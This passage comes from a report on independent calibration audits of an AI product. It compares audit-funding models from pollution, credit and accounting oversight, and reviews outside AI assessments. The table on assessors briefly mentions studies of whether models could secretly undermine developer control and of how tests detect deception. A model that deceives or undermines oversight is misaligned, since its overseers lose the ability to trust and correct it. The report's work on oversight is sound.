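The two versions performed almost identically. In the original order, 1.13 got 845 questions wrong and 1.14 got 840 wrong. After all eight orders, 1.13 had failed at least once on 1,076 questions and 1.14 on 1,079. Each version therefore lost more than a quarter of its initially correct answers at some point, only because the options had moved. Almeida had advertised Jev as giving similar answers to similar inputs. When the request stayed identical, both versions repeated their answers more consistently than six ordinary language models, but four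 of those six kept more of their correct answers when the order changed.

Two versions can be equally accurate but differently calibrated, since an update could raise every stated probability without changing any choice. It is unclear whether anyone has run the same calibration test on both versions. Deußer and colleagues published their requests and all of Jev's replies as a reference for later versions, so anyone could send the same requests to version 1.14 for about $10, without new labels.

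A comparison between versions would have to allow for random variation. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same 500 examples from each dataset to Jev 1.13.0 four times. Jev made the same choice in 96.4% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, but returned exactly the same probabilities in only 19.4% to 87.4%. Individual probabilities differed by up to 0.29, and ECE varied by up to 1.2 percentage points. A difference of one percentage point in ECE between versions, on a sample of that size, could therefore be random. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference is noise.

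The reference questions are also public, and Deußer and colleagues suspect that some were in Jev's training data. On the MMLU benchmark, Jev was more accurate on subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), although the company lists arithmetic as a weakness. Qwen and Gemma did worse on the calculation subjects. Shuffling the options did not lower Jev's score, which rules out memorised answer positions but not memorised questions. Training on these questions could also explain an apparent improvement in 1.14, so the comparison would need fresh questions as well.

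### How good an audit was it?

The testers worked quickly, spent little and used questions that TypeSafe did not choose. They found faults that agreement with larger models could not have revealed, and some published enough for others to check their work. Under a five-point tolerance for ECE, Jev's calibration would pass for requests to a virtual assistant but fail for hate speech. One clear failure is enough to reject a claim about "all answers". Disagreement over what counts as hate speech does not excuse the failure, because a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same kind of labels had an ECE of 0.069.

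The tests are much less useful to a customer who wants to know when to trust the number. Each team chose its own tasks, wording and formula, and on the only questions that two teams clearly shared, their results differed by more than four points. Most of the public datasets are old enough for Jev to have trained on them. The company never said which questions its claim covers or how much error it allows, so nobody can say what share of the promised range the tests covered. Because there is no schedule for repeating the tests, the calibration evidence is for a version that the company has already followed with a newer one.

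The crash study comes closest to a test that an auditor could repeat. Its texts come from real work, the right answer is clearly defined, and new texts arrive every day. The median judgment took a coder 7.4 seconds, so all 5,024 judgments amount to about ten hours of work. For each version of Jev, an auditor with access to the records could draw 400 accounts written after the company had finalized that version, and publish the result within weeks. The result would apply only to crash accounts, but that would be enough for a state agency that wanted to use Jev for them.

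## Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

None of the researchers who tested Jev has to test its next version. A continuing audit needs a steady budget and an organisation committed to repeating it, and whoever provides these gains some power over the results. A reader can ask six questions to judge how independent an audit is.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Whether the provider can replace an auditor after a bad report |
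| Who pays? | Where the fee comes from, and whether it depends on the result or on being hired again |
| Who controls access? | Whether the auditor buys the product or needs permission that the provider can withdraw |
| Who may delay or edit the report? | The contract terms on approval, redaction and timing |
| Who audits the auditor? | Whether someone else regrades a random sample of answers |
| What else does the auditor sell to the provider? | Consulting, software and shareholdings, and any job offers to the auditor's staff |

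### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

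- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a *back-check*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

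Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors.

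Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

The experiment tested the rules mainly as a package, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. The regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports were accurate. An AI provider that fails a calibration audit mostly risks its reputation and some sales. The improvement in honest reporting is therefore more likely to carry over to AI than the improvement in the plants' behaviour.

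An AI audit could copy the package fairly easily. A coordinator would keep a list of qualified teams, pick one at random for each provider and round, and pay every team the same fee from a common fund. A second team would then regrade a random sample of the answers. If the first team had passed off wrong answers as right in 2% of all cases, a sample of 300 would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one. At $5 an answer, regrading the sample would cost $1,500. Honest graders also make mistakes, so the coordinator should check whether the disagreements mostly favour the provider.

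### Credit ratings and company accounts

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the credit ratings that investors rely on. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two agencies when they were paid differently. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

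According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. That figure alone doesn't prove that issuers' fees inflated the ratings, because the agencies also misjudged the housing market. The comparison of Moody's and S&P is better evidence about how payment affects ratings.

Competition from an auditor paid by users may improve audits. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started rating it too. Customers of AI systems could likewise fund a second audit.

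Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. The board found that auditors had signed opinions without enough supporting evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accounts in those audits may still have been correct. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower.

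Inspecting auditors seems to improve their audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) were more likely than those in countries that blocked inspections to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

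The case against auditors selling other services is less clear. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. But *Do non-audit service fees impair auditor independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between those fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. An AI auditor should still disclose what else it sells to a provider, since disclosure costs almost nothing.

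### The FrontierMath dispute

AI testing has had its own funding dispute. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about this support, or that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

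Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He said Epoch had been unable to disclose the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had downloaded the benchmark long after it finalised o3's training data. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

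The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch used a different set of problems and perhaps less computing power than OpenAI had, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had misreported its own result.

The terms of OpenAI's funding may have mattered more than the money. A calibration auditor could accept funding from a provider more safely if the contract lets the auditor disclose the funding from the first day and gives the provider no access to unused questions. The provider's agreement not to train on the questions should also be in writing.

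### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began bringing outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

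A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. The table compares the terms of three assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Whether models could secretly undermine control by their developers | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception |
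| Duration | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about redactions | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
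| Other limits | Anthropic can narrow the scope | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The METR assessment in the table started in August, before Anthropic announced the wider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

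Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's account of the process. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

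METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Critics doubt that such an evaluator can be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR disclosed those ties. Its published disagreements are evidence that it hasn't simply been captured, but it still depends on AI companies for access.

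OpenAI's programme is more limited than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to what he described. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

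In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

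Even so, the terms are better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay every assessor, though some declined, and never tied payment to the results. A fee can still influence an assessor who hopes to be hired again.

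Two other arrangements raise questions about the evaluator's other dealings with the company it evaluates. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but was not yet available.

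### None of the announced work covers calibration

The announced assessments cover research speed, misaligned behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. None of them tests whether the probabilities that deployed products state match outcomes. OpenAI focuses its first assessments on models during training and internal use, mostly before customers get them.

A calibration audit needs much less from the provider. The auditor can buy the product, ask questions and score the replies without seeing source code or internal messages, so the report should need very little redaction. Any contract the auditor signs still matters. In the sample terms that OpenAI published in 2025, one clause exempts from confidentiality any results from publicly available models that researchers publish non-commercially. Another excerpt makes all of an assessor's work product confidential. An auditor who accepted a clause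 like the second to get usage records could lose the right to publish results that any customer could have obtained.

### Who could run a continuing audit

An illustrative budget helps in comparing possible hosts. Suppose five providers take part and the auditor uses the four-domain plan, with 4,000 fresh questions and 600 anchors in each round. Writing the fresh questions at $30 each costs $120,000. All five systems answer all 4,600 questions, and checking the 23,000 answers at $5 each costs $115,000. Four rounds a year cost $940,000, and five staff at $150,000 each bring the annual total to about $1.7 million.

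| Host | Cost and who pays | Supporters' case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Perhaps less than $1.7 million, from research grants | Expertise, academic freedom and open methods | Grants end, students leave, and journals prefer new findings to repeated tests |
| Nonprofit | About $1.7 million, from donors | It can specialise and move quickly | It depends on donors and perhaps on the providers' goodwill |
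| Public body | About $1.7 million plus administration, from taxpayers | Permanence and public accountability | A new government can change its priorities or cut its budget |
| Industry-funded pool | About $340,000 per provider, plus administration | Those who profit from the claims pay, but cannot choose the auditor | Providers may refuse to join or press for a weak audit |
| Exchange of self-computed scores | About $1.3 million for the centre, plus $460,000 for the providers' grading | Providers share the work, and every score has the same format | Providers grade themselves and need the answer key |

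Chatbot Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors that year, and then began selling evaluations to model developers. A university that hosts an audit could prevent it from becoming a similar business by keeping ownership of the questions and the archive.

A nonprofit can apply one procedure to several competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. A nonprofit may also be able to raise enough money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly 40 times the yearly budget above, though it raised that money for other work.

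The closest public precedent is the face recognition testing of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run a continuing evaluation since 2017. Developers submit algorithms for free, and NIST tests them on images it keeps private and publishes the results. It limits how often each developer can submit. However, the submitted algorithms may differ from the ones developers sell.

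The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory pool. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, mostly from fees that listed companies pay according to their market value. An AI pool could set fees by revenue, because $340,000 a year would be a heavy burden for a start-up such as TypeSafe. Without a law, however, a provider that expects to fail can stay out of the pool. The auditor should test that provider's product anyway and split the cost among the providers in the pool.

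An exchange like the World Meteorological Organization's, in which providers do the grading, would lower the central cost by only about a quarter, assuming 300 spot checks per provider in each round. Most of the budget goes to questions and staff. Providers would also need the answers to the anchor questions to compute their own scores, which would make those questions useless for later versions. The exchange suits questions that the auditor uses only once, as long as each provider submits its answers before it receives the key.

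Providers have two reasonable objections, one of which is confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some information, such as details of computing and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to protect internal documents, but a calibration audit doesn't need them. For usage records, the auditor can ask for totals or examine the records in a secure environment.

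The other objection is the burden on staff. The METR assessment involved about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, and a provider might receive similar requests from several evaluators, each with its own format. A calibration audit run through ordinary accounts requires almost no staff time until the provider reviews the draft report. One shared audit would also spare the provider from answering several.

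The arrangement with the best evidence would combine several hosts. A pool would collect the money, a coordinator would assign university and nonprofit teams by lot, and another team would recheck their work. Until enough providers agree to a pool, a donor-funded nonprofit or university could start alone, since it can buy the products without any provider's consent.

### Rules for publishing the results

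The auditor should announce publication dates a year in advance and not let providers postpone them. If a verdict is valid for only three months, a one-month delay removes a third of the time in which people can use it. Patients need to know immediately if a product is overconfident about medicine doses, and attackers gain little from that information. Delays make sense for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a published flaw before the company has a fix.

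Before each round, the auditor should publish the weights, tolerances, scoring rules and rules for excluding answers, along with a hash that can later prove the secret questions did not change. The report should state the exact test conditions. OpenAI asks outside evaluators for something similar, and cites a hacking test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

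Every round that starts should lead to a published result, including failures, inconclusive results and rounds that the auditor abandons. If a provider withdraws access or narrows the scope, the report should give the date and the reason. Readers can then see a gap in the series, and the provider cannot hide a bad result by ending its cooperation.

A right of reply protects against mistakes by the auditor. The provider could receive its own results ten working days before publication, point out factual errors and add a signed response of fixed length, but it should have no power to change the verdict. Replies can also help readers interpret results. In the o3 case, OpenAI explained that the public model differed from the one it had tested in December, which helped readers understand the two scores.

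Appeals can favour the provider, because it has reason to report only the grading errors that count against it. Suppose the graders wrongly mark 20 of 1,000 answers as wrong and another 20 as right, so the errors cancel. If the provider reports only the first 20, correcting them raises measured accuracy two percentage points above the truth. An auditor that accepts appeals should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. If the fault is in the answer key, the auditor should rescore every provider.

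The auditor should keep the original report online next to any corrected version, with a dated list of changes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review, an updated one that accounted for planned changes to Anthropic's report, and a list of the differences. The original review had found, among other problems, that Anthropic counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In a March review, METR (2026) also marked all five redactions with a footnote and judged whether the stated reason was appropriate.
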